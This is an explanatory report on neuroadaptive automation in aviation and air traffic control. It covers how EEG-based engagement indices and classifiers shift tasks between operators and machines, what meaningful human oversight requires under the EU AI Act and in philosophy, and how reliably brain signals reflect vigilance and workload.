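# Neuroadaptive Automation and Human Oversight

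## What is neuroadaptive automation, and what does meaningful oversight require?

Neuroadaptive automation changes how much of the work it does based on measurements of its operator's brain activity. The measurements usually come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Such a system can take over a task when the signals suggest that the operator has too much to do, and give a task back when they suggest that the operator's attention is fading. Researchers have built and tested these systems since the 1990s, mostly for aviation.

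*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system, in which an air traffic controller monitors a largely automated radar screen. Planning software works out the order in which aircraft will land, calculates commands such as "descend" or "reduce", and sends them to the simulated aircraft at the right moment. The controller watches the arrivals and departures and steps in only for emergencies or conflicts, which are very rare. EEG electrodes and an eye tracker record the controller. If the readings indicate that vigilance is falling, the interface drops from its highest level of automation to a lower one, and the controller takes over some of the software's tasks, such as accepting each incoming aircraft. The designers reason that a person with something to do stays more involved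 than a person who only watches.

So the controller is there to catch the software's mistakes, and the software is also checking on the controller.

### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the controller's job in this example supervisory control. The operator monitors an automated process, watches for deviations and failures, and takes over when necessary. This is a different kind of work from directing traffic by hand, because the controller mostly scans instead of planning, choosing between responses and carrying them out. Di Flumeri and colleagues borrow the phrase "substitution myth" for the belief that a designer can replace a person's activity with a machine's and leave everything else unchanged. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, add that handing part of a task to a machine creates the new work of monitoring, communicating and coordinating,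 because the machine does the task while the person still answers for the result.

People do some of this new work badly. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The aviation researcher Charles Billings wrote in 1991, "Few tasks are more soporific than watching a highly automated vehicle drone on." Operators also become complacent, checking the automation too little because it is usually right. The NASA memorandum *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) treats complacency as a natural result of automation that works as advertised, which seems fairer than treating it as a character flaw. Operators who rarely control the process themselves can lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes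 next. Their skills also decay when they don't practise them.

An operator in this condition is "out of the loop": they have lost track of the automated process and are slow to take it over. Prinzel largely blames over-reliance on automation for several well-known accidents and near-disasters, including the 1985 plunge of a China Airlines Boeing 747 from 41,000 to 9,500 feet over the Pacific and the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 at Cali, Colombia.

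Prinzel uses an argument from the psychologist James Reason to argue against removing the human operator as the weak part of the system. Accident records count the times human error led to disaster, but nobody can count the accidents that never happened because a human stepped in. The records therefore make the operator look like a source of error, when the operator may also be the last safeguard against it.

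### How much automation, and who changes it

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation that human-factors researchers still use. At the lowest level, the person does the whole task except operating the machine, and at the highest, the computer does everything autonomously. At levels in between, the computer may suggest options and propose one of them, choose an action and perform it if the person approves, or choose an action and perform it unless the person disapproves. The difference between the last two matters for oversight because, if the operator isn't paying attention, a computer that needs approval will wait, while one that only needs the absence of an objection will go ahead.

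A single scale was too coarse, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided it by function. A system can gather information, analyse it, select a decision and carry out an action. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a workplace might fully automate gathering information but hardly automate carrying out actions. In air traffic control, the four functions would be collecting radar positions and flight plans, combining them into a picture of the traffic, choosing speeds, headings and altitudes, and getting pilots to follow the instructions.

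Levels of automation, even in the refined version, describe who performs a task but not who has responsibility or authority, as Feigh and colleagues point out. Responsibility concerns who answers for the outcome, and authority concerns who may change how the task is done, including who does it. An operator may be responsible for a result while something else limits how they can achieve it. The researcher David Woods called this an authority–responsibility double bind.

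The level of automation can also change during use. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), separates three arrangements by whether the level changes, and who or what changes it. In fixed automation, which the review calls static, the designers set the division of labour in advance. For example, an autopilot manages the flight path at a set level until the pilot intervenes. In adaptable automation, the operator adjusts the level, taking more help in a busy phase of flight and less in a quiet one. In adaptive automation, the system adjusts the level without being asked.

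The line between fixed and adaptable automation is blurry, since a pilot who switches off an autopilot has changed who is flying. The distinction between adaptable and adaptive automation is the one that matters for oversight. Adaptable automation leaves the choice with the operator but, as Vogl and colleagues observe, gives an extra task to someone who may already be overtaxed. Adaptive automation removes that task but also takes part of the choice away from the operator.

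Neuroadaptive automation is adaptive automation that uses brain activity as its trigger, the event or measurement that makes the system change who does a task. Brain signals can also make a system simplify a display, hold back messages or switch from text to sound. According to *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006), American "augmented cognition" research in the early 2000s concentrated almost entirely on displays. Moving tasks between person and machine raises the harder questions about oversight, because it changes what the overseer is doing.

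### What can trigger a change

Brain activity is one trigger among several. A review by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, which Prinzel summarises, sorted the candidates into five groups:

- Critical events in the environment. A ground-collision system under test for the F-16 fighter around 2000 gave the pilot a five-second warning of terrain. If the pilot did not begin to avoid it within a set time, the system took control, flew the aircraft clear, and returned control with the message "You got it".
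- The operator's performance. The system tracks how well the person is doing and steps in when the results leave an acceptable range.
- Models of the operator. Software infers what the person is trying to do and what help would be useful.
- Physiology. Besides EEG, the candidates include heart-rate variability, pupil diameter, eye blinks and the electrical activity of the skin.
- Hybrids of these, such as a performance measure combined with a physiological one.

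Feigh and colleagues give a wider list that also includes the state of the machine, the mission phase, the time and the aircraft's location. For example, a system can return a task to manual control at regular intervals, regardless of the operator's condition.

Not all physiological triggers are brain signals. A system that responds only to heart rate or pupil size is adaptive but not neuroadaptive. The air traffic system described above is mixed because it combines EEG with eye tracking. Without further evidence, a good result from such a system cannot be attributed to the EEG alone.

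Early work relied on models of the operator. The US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA developed the Pilot's Associate from the mid-1980s under two contracts of about 40 million dollars each. The system deduced a fighter pilot's intentions from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. Its developers discussed brain and body signals but, as Miller and Dorneich recount, mostly left them out, partly because the sensing technology of the time was not ready.

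The other triggers have weaknesses that better sensors do not fix. An event trigger does not account for the operator's state, so the same storm or traffic peak sets it off whether the operator is fresh or exhausted. A performance trigger depends on measuring what the operator does, but a supervisor who only watches presses few buttons and gives few commands, which leaves the system almost no behaviour to measure. Two controllers can sit equally still in front of the same screen while one follows every aircraft and the other's mind wanders. The difference is likely to show in their behaviour only when the inattentive controller misses a conflict. Di Flumeri and colleagues likewise warn that a fall in performance becomes measurable only "after the fact".

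Physiological signals can be recorded continuously, even when the operator is doing nothing, and without interrupting the work with questions or test tasks. The theory behind their use goes back to psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman, who in the 1970s described attention as a limited pool of capacity. On this view, mental workload is the share of that capacity that a task uses. Researchers cannot observe the capacity directly, but bodily signs such as pupil size vary with task difficulty, and researchers hoped that brain signals would track demand and alertness more closely. An EEG reading is therefore indirect evidence about attention, and researchers have to determine by experiment how good that evidence is.

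This arrangement is called a passive brain–computer interface. Information flows one way, from operator to machine, while the operator works and without the operator giving any command. An active interface instead relies on brain signals that a person produces deliberately, for example to move a cursor.

### What oversight requires

A person can sit beside a machine all day without overseeing it in any useful sense. Meaningful oversight takes four capacities:

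1. to notice that the automation has made an error;
2. to understand the error well enough to know what to do about it;
3. to correct it in time;
4. to hold the authority to do so.

A loss of vigilance mainly impairs noticing, a loss of situation awareness impairs understanding, and a loss of skill impairs correction. Oversight also requires authority, which even a perfectly alert operator can lack because it depends on how an organisation and its designers arrange the work.

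Much of this has a basis in law. The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its human overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and address anomalies and malfunctions. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, and to interpret that output correctly. They must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

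The first three items correspond closely to noticing and understanding, and the last two to correcting. Article 14 sets no time limit, so "in time" is an addition, but aviation needs it because a controller has to understand and correct a problem before two aircraft collide. The power to override already implies some authority, and *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, explicitly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

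These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

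The Act affects aviation mainly indirectly. Article 108, in application since 27 July 2026, requires EU rule-makers to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when they write aviation rules on AI safety components, which is a looser duty than applying them word for word. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also stated that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked regulators to check whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This addresses a gap in Article 14, which concerns what a system must enable people to do. A provider could supply every display and button the article calls for and still leave oversight to an operator who is half asleep.

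Philosophers have approached the same problem in terms of responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through debates about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that it was necessary but few could define it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it by two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person in the chain of design and use is in a position to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Having a person ready to press a button does not by itself satisfy either condition, and someone who does not understand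 what the machine is doing fails the second.

Their account is wider than the four capacities. Under it, an outcome can trace back to a designer, for example, and no one has to operate the machine from moment to moment. The four capacities concern the operator on shift, who has to deal with an automation failure as it happens.

### The overseer under observation

In neuroadaptive automation, the machine also monitors that operator and adjusts their work when they seem to be going wrong. This is an odd position for someone described in both the law and the philosophy as watching the machine and adjusting it when it goes wrong.

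There is a good case for this, because controllers who aren't paying attention won't notice when they need to use their right to override. If returning some of the work restores their attention, the system has protected the capacity on which the other three depend and partly addressed the weakness that Article 14 leaves open. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system would be tracking a reason that its designers, and presumably most controllers, endorse, which is that somebody should be alert when the software fails.

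This arrangement reduces the controller's authority. The system determines when the controller works and on what, using evidence that the controller cannot feel and may not be able to see. The controller is still responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, which is a new form of Woods's double bind. The software that estimates vigilance, like any automation, can also fail. It may miss a lapse, in which case nobody is watching the traffic and nothing has detected the problem. It may also raise a false alarm. A controller who is calm because traffic is light might produce much the same readings as one who has stopped paying attention. Tasks would then start to arrive for no visible reason, and the controller, whose job is to catch the system's errors, would first have to work out that it had misjudged their attention.

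## How does the loop turn brain activity into a change of control?

By the 1970s, engineers were proposing that tasks should move between operator and machine according to the operator's workload, but the early proposals did not specify which measurement should trigger the switch. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University in Virginia had to choose one when they built a working system in the 1990s. They called the system biocybernetic, meaning that a signal from the body controls a machine. In most of their experiments, students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on a cross, a simple stand-in for part of a pilot's work. The student's EEG determined whether the system was in manual mode, in which the student did the tracking, or automatic mode, in which the computer did it while the student watched.

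The system is a loop because each change of mode alters what the person is doing. That alters the EEG, which may trigger the next change.

### From the scalp to a single number

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) describe the loop most fully in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*. They recorded from four electrodes, one at the top of the head and three further back, and compared each with a reference electrode behind the left ear. Before recording, they cleaned and lightly abraded the scalp and filled the electrodes with conductive gel, because the signal is weak and poor contact ruins it.

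Blinks, clenched jaws and head movements also produce voltages at the scalp, often larger than those from the brain. The software therefore cut the recording into pieces of about two and a half seconds, called epochs. If the voltage in any channel stayed above a preset limit for more than a quarter of an epoch, the software marked the epoch as an artefact, entered a zero for it, and left the zero out of later averages. It had to leave the zero out because nine good readings of 6.0 and one zero would average 5.4, making an engaged operator seem to have lost focus.

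In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues note that a similar check typically rejects less than 1% of a person's data. Their participants sat still in a laboratory. Movement matters much more in realistic work, so Di Flumeri and colleagues, whose air traffic system appeared in the previous section, used one electrode to remove blinks and then three separate tests to find other artefacts.

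Next the software applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a wave down into the frequencies that make it up, and adds up the power (roughly, the strength of the signal) in three bands. Theta runs from 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha from 8 to 13 and beta from 13 to 22. Theta and alpha tend to grow as people become less vigilant, and beta tends to grow as they become more alert. The engagement index puts the three together:

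engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The 20 only changes the scale. Bailey and colleagues give the usual range as 2 to 20, with higher values meaning more engagement. They also convert the power in each band to a percentage of the total power. With one electrode this would make no difference, because the total cancels out of the ratio, but with four it stops the electrode with the strongest signal from dominating the result.

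Combining three measurements into one number loses information. The index is 5.0 when beta is 12 and alpha and theta add up to 48, but also when beta is 10 and the other two add up to 40. If two people have the same index, the software will respond to them identically, even if beta has fallen in one and alpha and theta have risen in the other.

A single epoch is too noisy to act on, so the software averages the index over a sliding window. Prinzel and colleagues used a 20-second window that moved forward every 2 seconds. The earliest version of the system used a 40-second window with the same 2-second update.

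Finally, the software compares the average with the operator's own baseline, since a normal reading for one person may be low for another. Prinzel and colleagues measured the baseline while participants sat quietly, whereas Bailey and colleagues measured it during 20 minutes of practice at the tasks. The same brain activity could count as "engaged" against a resting baseline but not against a practice baseline, because an operator can be more engaged than at rest but less engaged than usual at the tasks.

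### From the number to a handoff

Under the standard rule, called negative feedback, the system gives the task to the person when the index is low and to the machine when it is high. The feedback is "negative" because the system counteracts the change it has measured, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room.

Here is an invented example. An operator has a baseline of 6.0, and the designers allow a band of 0.4 on either side, so that nothing happens while the index is between 5.6 and 6.4. The window average shows relative powers of 12 for beta, 20 for alpha and 28 for theta:

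20 × 12 / (20 + 28) = 5.0

This is below 5.6, so the task goes to the person. Some time later the powers are 15, 18 and 26:

20 × 15 / (18 + 26) ≈ 6.8

This is above 6.4, so the task goes to the machine.

The second handoff takes the work away from someone who is thoroughly engaged, which may seem perverse. The designers reason that a high reading indicates a heavy mental workload, which the machine should relieve. But the handoff happens whether the operator is about to be overwhelmed or is absorbed in the task and coping well. The rule aims at a moderate level of engagement, which may not be the level at which a particular person does a particular job best.

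The earliest version of the system used the slope of the index instead of a baseline, switching the task to manual when successive values were falling and to automatic when they were rising. Prinzel and colleagues explain that this rule could automate the task while the operator was still far below normal. If an operator with a baseline of 6.0 sinks to 3.0 and then recovers to 3.4, for example, the slope is positive, so the system automates the task. Comparing the index with a baseline avoids this mistake. It also allows more than two settings, because the software can measure how far the operator is from normal as well as which way the index is moving. *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) tested both rules in separate experiments. With either one, people tracked better under negative feedback than under the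 reverse arrangement, so the choice of rule made less difference than this argument might suggest.

*Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters* (Freeman, 2000) used a band that extended 0.4 standard deviations on either side of each person's baseline. A standard deviation measures how much that person's readings normally vary, so the band was wider for people with more variable readings. The system changed the pace of a task rather than handing it over. Participants watched pairs of lines flash on a screen and looked for slightly taller pairs. The screen showed 20 pairs per minute when the index was inside the band, 60 when it was below, and 6 when it was above.

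### Delay and rapid switching

Averaging makes the reading steadier but delays its response to a change. For the same invented operator, the window average starts at the baseline of 6.0, and the lower limit is 5.6. Attention suddenly lapses, and every new 2-second reading is 4.0. A 20-second window holds ten readings, so each low one pulls the average down by 0.2. After three of them the average is 5.4, below the limit, and control of the task switches 6 seconds after the lapse began. A 40-second window holds twenty readings, so the same switch takes 10 seconds.

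The delay is longer when the lapse is milder. If the new readings are 5.4 instead of 4.0, the 20-second window takes 14 seconds to trigger a change and the 40-second window takes 28. Short lapses don't trigger one at all. Two readings of 4.0, or four seconds of inattention, lower the 20-second average to exactly 5.6, which isn't low enough. With the 40-second window, the same kind of lapse could last eight seconds without causing a change. Eight seconds of inattention may be harmless at a radar screen but very harmful in a car, so a sensible window length depends on how fast things can go wrong.

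The width of the band creates a similar trade-off. Suppose the window average goes 5.9, 6.1, 5.8, 6.2, 5.9. A system with no band, which switches whenever the average crosses 6.0, would move the task four times in eight seconds, while a system with a band of 0.4 on either side would not move it at all. But a wide band also lets the operator's attention drift some distance from normal before the system responds, and if the band is too wide, the system will hardly ever respond to brain activity in practice.

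The real systems switched control quickly, probably too quickly for landing an aircraft. Prinzel and colleagues used no band, and under negative feedback, control of the tracking task switched about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, each period of automation lasted 10 seconds on average.

Some evidence on fast switching comes from experiments that changed modes on a fixed schedule rather than in response to brain activity. Prinzel and colleagues describe two of them. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested six pilots on cycles of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and the pilots tracked best on the shortest. Hadley and colleagues (1998) found the same with nine participants, who also rated the 15-second cycle as significantly more work. In the five seconds after a change of mode, their brains' response to a rare tone was smaller and later than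 with the slower cycles. The researchers concluded that people did better on the short cycle but worked harder to do so. The joystick task also requires no knowledge of earlier events, since participants only need to know the circle's current position. An air traffic controller who receives a task has to find out which aircraft have already had instructions, and has to do this again at every handoff.

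Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, listed three settings that researchers still had to vary systematically: the length of the window, the interval between updates and the size of the change needed to cause a switch. The settings above are therefore mostly conventions, yet they determine how the system responds to an operator at least as much as the formula does.

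### Why this index?

Beta over alpha plus theta is one of many possible combinations. Earlier work offered some hints. For example, the psychologist Joel Lubar found that the ratio of beta to theta distinguished children with attention deficit disorder from other children. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose between the candidates with a test borrowed from control engineering. They ran people in the loop with seven definitions of the index, four candidates and three controls, and recorded when the mode switched. They did this under negative feedback and under positive feedback, which reverses the rule by giving the task to the person when the index is rising and to the machine when it is falling.

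To see why this is a test, suppose that doing the task raises the index and watching the machine do it lowers it. Under negative feedback, the person gets the task when the index falls. Doing it raises the index, so the task returns to the machine and the index falls again, producing short, regular cycles. Under positive feedback, the person gets the task when the index rises. Doing it raises the index further, so the person keeps the task. The spells in each mode become longer and more irregular, and end only when something else disturbs the reading.

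Pope and colleagues called the first pattern stable and the second unstable. "Stable" describes the operator's measured state, which should stay near one level even though the task keeps switching between the operator and the automation.

If the index were unrelated to who is doing the task, switching modes would not affect it, and the two rules should produce about the same number of switches because they are mirror images. The difference between the two switching patterns therefore shows how strongly an index responds to the mode. Of the candidates, beta/(alpha + theta) showed the clearest difference.

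Pope and colleagues tested only six participants and, as Freeman points out, reported only how many spells occurred in each mode, not how well anyone performed. Freeman repeated the test in 1995 with 36 people, twelve for each of three indices. Across three 16-minute trials, beta/(alpha + theta) consistently produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive feedback. The other two indices, beta/alpha and 1/alpha, showed no consistent pattern and, if anything, tended to produce more switches under positive feedback. Prinzel and colleagues later counted about 69 switches under negative feedback and 51 under positive feedback. The finding was therefore replicated, although by the same circle of researchers.

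The test is elegant because it needs no independent measure of attention, but this is also its main weakness. It shows that the index changes with the task mode, but not that attention is the reason. A person has to move one hand and follow a target closely with their eyes in manual mode but not in automatic mode, so an index that responded to hand movement would also pass the test.

Freeman was aware of this problem and chose the line-watching experiment partly because it needed almost no movement. Two comparison groups saw the lines at a constant rate, one at 60 pairs a minute and the other at 6. The fast group had higher index values for much of the session but caught a smaller share of the targets, which makes it hard to treat the index as a measure of attention. Freeman suggested that the fast rate made people more aroused but less able to attend. If so, a system that speeds up the work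 whenever the index falls could return the index to normal while making the operator worse at the job.

Under negative feedback, the system gives the machine the tracking task when the index is high, so high readings occur mostly in automatic mode. Prinzel and colleagues found an average index of 11.5 while the machine was tracking and 8.2 while people were tracking by hand. This difference does not show that automation engages people, because the switching rule produces it. Under positive feedback the order reverses, with 11.9 in manual mode and 8.1 in automatic mode.

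The sizes of these differences are more informative. If negative feedback held people near a target, the readings in the two modes should be much closer together than under positive feedback. The gap was 3.2 points under negative feedback, only slightly smaller than the 3.8 points under positive feedback. Freeman noticed something similar in the beta and theta readings in 1995 and suspected the slope rule was the cause, but Prinzel and colleagues replaced that rule with a baseline and still got a wide gap. Any rule that sorts readings into high and low will produce some gap, but these averages are still weak evidence that the loop steadied anyone's engagement.

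### Training the system on each operator

The formula gives every operator's brain waves the same weights, and only the baseline is personal. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2019) reports that the formula's raw index was volatile in real time in earlier studies, and that a video game that used it to set difficulty changed level too quickly and at times overloaded the players.

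Later systems often use a classifier instead, a program that learns from examples which patterns of brain activity go with which state. Di Flumeri and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each air traffic controller. Brain rhythms differ slightly in frequency from person to person, so they first recorded a minute with the controller's eyes closed, found the peak of the alpha rhythm, and set the boundaries of all the frequency bands relative to it. The controller then monitored highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. They labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance".

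From these examples the classifier selects the features that best separate the two states, a feature being the power at one frequency at one electrode. It gives each a weight and then combines them in a linear discriminant function:

y = (w₁ × f₁) + (w₂ × f₂) + … + b

Each f is the current value of a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and the bias so that y is near 1 for the high-vigilance examples and near 0 for the low-vigilance ones. In an invented example with only two features, beta power and theta power, the weights might be 0.2 and −0.2 and the bias 3.2. A beta of 15 and a theta of 26 give a y of 1.0, and a beta of 12 and a theta of 28 give 0. A new reading of 14 and 27 gives 0.6, slightly closer to the high-vigilance value. For another controller, training might give theta hardly any weight and give much more to alpha power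 at the back of the head.

The software calculates y several times a second, smooths it with a 30-second moving average and compares the result with a personal threshold. It can change the level of automation only every five minutes, and lowers it if vigilance was mostly low during the previous five. This avoids the rapid switching of the NASA experiments but causes a long delay. If "mostly" means more than half the time, a lapse that begins just after the middle of one period will not lower the automation until the end of the next, about seven and a half minutes later.

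The labels are the weak point of this method because nobody checked whether each controller was alert in the first five minutes and inattentive in the last five. The researchers had good reason to expect this, since vigilance is known to fall during monotonous work, and they encouraged it by asking two questions about the traffic early on and none afterwards. But the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the early period from the late one, which could include answering questions or electrode gel drying out. If a controller stayed alert for all 15 minutes, the system would be trained to tell alertness from inattention on data that contained only alertness, and it would apply the result as it would for any other controller.

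Karran and colleagues train their classifier on a short calibration task and then let its thresholds adapt while the operator works. This should help when the signal drifts for technical reasons. But if the thresholds fall as the operator tires, the system may start to classify inattention as normal.

The basic design has changed little since the 1990s. In *A Neuroadaptive Cognitive Deployment Framework for Human–System Integration*, Cripe (2026) again proposes to calculate EEG features over sliding windows and compare them with personal thresholds. A logistic function would convert a weighted sum of the differences into an estimated risk of overload between 0 and 1, and the system would respond when that risk passed a limit. Cripe has so far tested only measures from resting EEG and leaves the real-time loop to future work.

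### What to do about low vigilance

None of this determines how a system should respond when brain activity suggests that the operator's attention is fading. Handing work back, as the NASA loop does, turns the operator from a supervisor into a participant. The work may restore their attention, but they receive it when they are least ready for it, and they still have to supervise whatever remains automated.

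In the system of Di Flumeri and colleagues, the highest level of automation resolves short-term conflicts between aircraft by itself. The lower level highlights the aircraft involved and requires the controller to act. The system switches to the lower level when vigilance falls, so the controller loses an automatic safeguard when their attention is poorest. To help compensate, the screen highlights any conflict predicted within 60 seconds and any aircraft the controller has not looked at for the time it takes to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots. The system also shows a larger area of airspace and prompts the controller with questions about the traffic. Because it both returns work to the controller and adds alerts, a good result could come from either.

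The system can also alert the operator without changing who controls the task. One abstract in the conference collection *Real-Time Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Automation Systems* (Boucsein, Miyake and Fairclough, 2005) suggests that a flight system might alert the pilot when vigilance is low, and take over more of the work only when workload is high. (Its measurements were of heart rate and the skin's electrical activity, so this was not a neuroadaptive system.) Karran and colleagues used EEG to control an on-screen cue that lets people regulate their own attention, without reassigning any task. An alert interferes with the operator's role less than the other possible responses do. Operators remain supervisors with the same authority over the same automation, and never have to work out who is doing what. But an alert gives them nothing to do, so the monotony that caused the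 lapse continues. They may also learn to ignore it if it is often wrong.

The machine could instead take over when a person disengages. Positive feedback works this way, and the NASA researchers used it as a comparison because they expected automation to lower a disengaged person's engagement further. Takeover makes sense in an emergency. The F-16 ground-collision system described earlier took control because a pilot who does not respond to a terrain warning may be unconscious, and there was no time to check.

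Handing control to the automation when EEG readings are low makes much less sense if the operator's whole job is to supervise. The automation already does nearly all the work, so it can only take over the checking and the power to approve or refuse. A system that used to wait for the operator's approval might then act without it, leaving nobody to oversee the machine. The designers would also need a rule for returning that authority to the operator. The EEG is a poor basis for this rule because an operator with nothing left to do may keep producing the low readings that put the machine in charge.

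## How reliably do the signals show an operator's state?

Every version of the loop depends on an assumption about what the EEG reading means. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Bjegojević, Pušica et al., 2024) lists earlier work that used the engagement index to measure engagement, attention, vigilance, alertness and workload. The index is unlikely to measure all of these well, because one can rise while another falls.

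### Four different states

Arousal is how awake and physically activated a person is, and engagement is how much attention they are giving to a task. Both differ from mental workload and situation awareness. A controller who has just had an argument on the phone is highly aroused but may be ignoring the radar. A controller absorbed in one difficult arrival is engaged and busy but may have lost track of everything else. On a quiet night, an experienced controller can know where every aircraft is with hardly any effort.

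Situation awareness differs from the other three because it depends on the world as well as the person. Two controllers watching different flights may be equally alert and equally sure that their own flight is level at 6,000 feet. If one flight is level and the other is descending, only one controller is aware of the situation, but their brain activity need not differ.

A high engagement reading is also an unreliable sign of good oversight, because it does not show what the operator is engaged with. People who are concentrating hard on one thing can fail to notice an alarm, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*, ten volunteers flew a demanding route in a real aircraft and missed 36% of the auditory alarms. In *EEG-engagement index and auditory alarm misperception*, Dehais, Roy and colleagues (2018) also studied missed alarms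 in real flight. According to a summary by Bjegojević and colleagues, the engagement index was higher when the flying was difficult, and people then missed more of the sounds.

Bjegojević and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to show what an operator is attending to and EEG to show how attentive they are. This helps, although people can look straight at something without noticing it.

### Do the indices track vigilance and workload?

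A direct way to test a measure of vigilance is to have people do a tedious task until they start missing things, and see whether the measure changes. Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews (2014), in *Use of EEG Workload Indices for Diagnostic Monitoring of Vigilance Decrement*, compared five EEG measures in 92 people who kept watch for 40 minutes. *Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices*, a 2012 conference paper by the same researchers, describes the task in more detail. In each ten-minute period, 400 items appeared for 80 milliseconds each, and only ten showed two aircraft on a collision course. For half of the participants, a cue word warned that one of these targets was probably coming, which made the task easier.

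Detection rates fell over the 40 minutes, as expected. Power in the lower part of the alpha band, from 8 to 10.9 cycles per second, tracked this decline best, rising as people missed more targets. The engagement index showed no significant change over time, even though the NASA loop used it to detect fading attention. It distinguished people with useful cues from those without them only in the last ten minutes.

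A third measure, the task load index, divides theta power at the front of the head by alpha power further back. Researchers expect it to rise with mental effort, but it fell as the watch went on and was higher in the easier version of the task.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* gives the alpha result some support. It used a ten-minute reaction-time test to choose EEG features for later work with professional air traffic controllers. Reactions slowed between the first and the ninth minute, and alpha power at the back of the head was again among the features that changed most clearly.

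Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023), in *Don’t think twice, it’s all right?*, tested the engagement index and the task load index with data from two experiments designed to separate workload from fatigue. Both took place in an Airbus A321 simulator at the German Aerospace Center. In the first, 35 people listened to a series of headings and entered either the latest one or an earlier one (one, two or three headings back). The engagement index did not distinguish between any of the four difficulty levels. In the second, 31 people did one version of the task for 90 minutes. The engagement index dropped after the first few minutes and then stayed roughly level, which Hamann and Carstengerdes think reflects learning more than fatigue.

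The task load index rose with difficulty in this simulator, the opposite of what Kamzanova and colleagues found. It also rose slightly with time, so an increase could mean that the work had become harder or that the person was getting tired. Theta power from a single electrode at the front of the head distinguished difficulty levels better than either index.

The experiment by Bjegojević and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the usual interpretation of the engagement index. They analysed data from 57 people who clicked on a drifting scale whenever a marker appeared, sometimes while also handling radio messages or fuel. In four of the five test periods, people with higher engagement readings reacted more slowly. The researchers suggest that the index reflects the effort of keeping up. If so, a low reading may come from someone who is doing the job well and finds it easy, and a system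 that treats this reading as a lapse would intervene unnecessarily.

Measures of workload are also inconsistent with one another. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, oxygen levels in the frontal cortex and eye movements while 150 people worked through four simulated military monitoring tasks. Several of the measures responded to differences between the tasks, and individually the measures gave consistent readings. But a statistical analysis found no common factor, as it should have if they all measured one underlying quantity, because people who scored high on one measure would then tend to score high on the others. A companion paper, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), found several factors,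 each tied to a single bodily system.

A system that uses EEG and one that uses heart rate could therefore disagree about whether the same controller is overloaded, and neither would obviously be wrong. Both papers advise particular caution about individual operators. Most evidence in this field consists of group averages, but a neuroadaptive system has to make decisions about one person.

Even a real change in brain activity can have several explanations. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, a systematic review, reports increases in alpha power with stress, fatigue, mind wandering, declining vigilance and drowsiness. These states call for different responses. Giving a controller more work might help if their mind is wandering, but it is a poor remedy for stress and could be dangerous if they are drowsy.

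### Muscles and eyes

Muscle and eye artefacts can look like changes in the operator's state. Muscles in the jaw, scalp and neck produce fast activity that overlaps with the beta band and the faster gamma band. Blinks and eye movements produce slow activity, strongest at the forehead, that overlaps with the theta band and the slower delta band. A clenched jaw can therefore resemble engagement, and frequent blinking can resemble drowsiness. Air traffic controllers sit fairly still, which reduces muscle artefacts, but they talk for much of their shift, which adds them.

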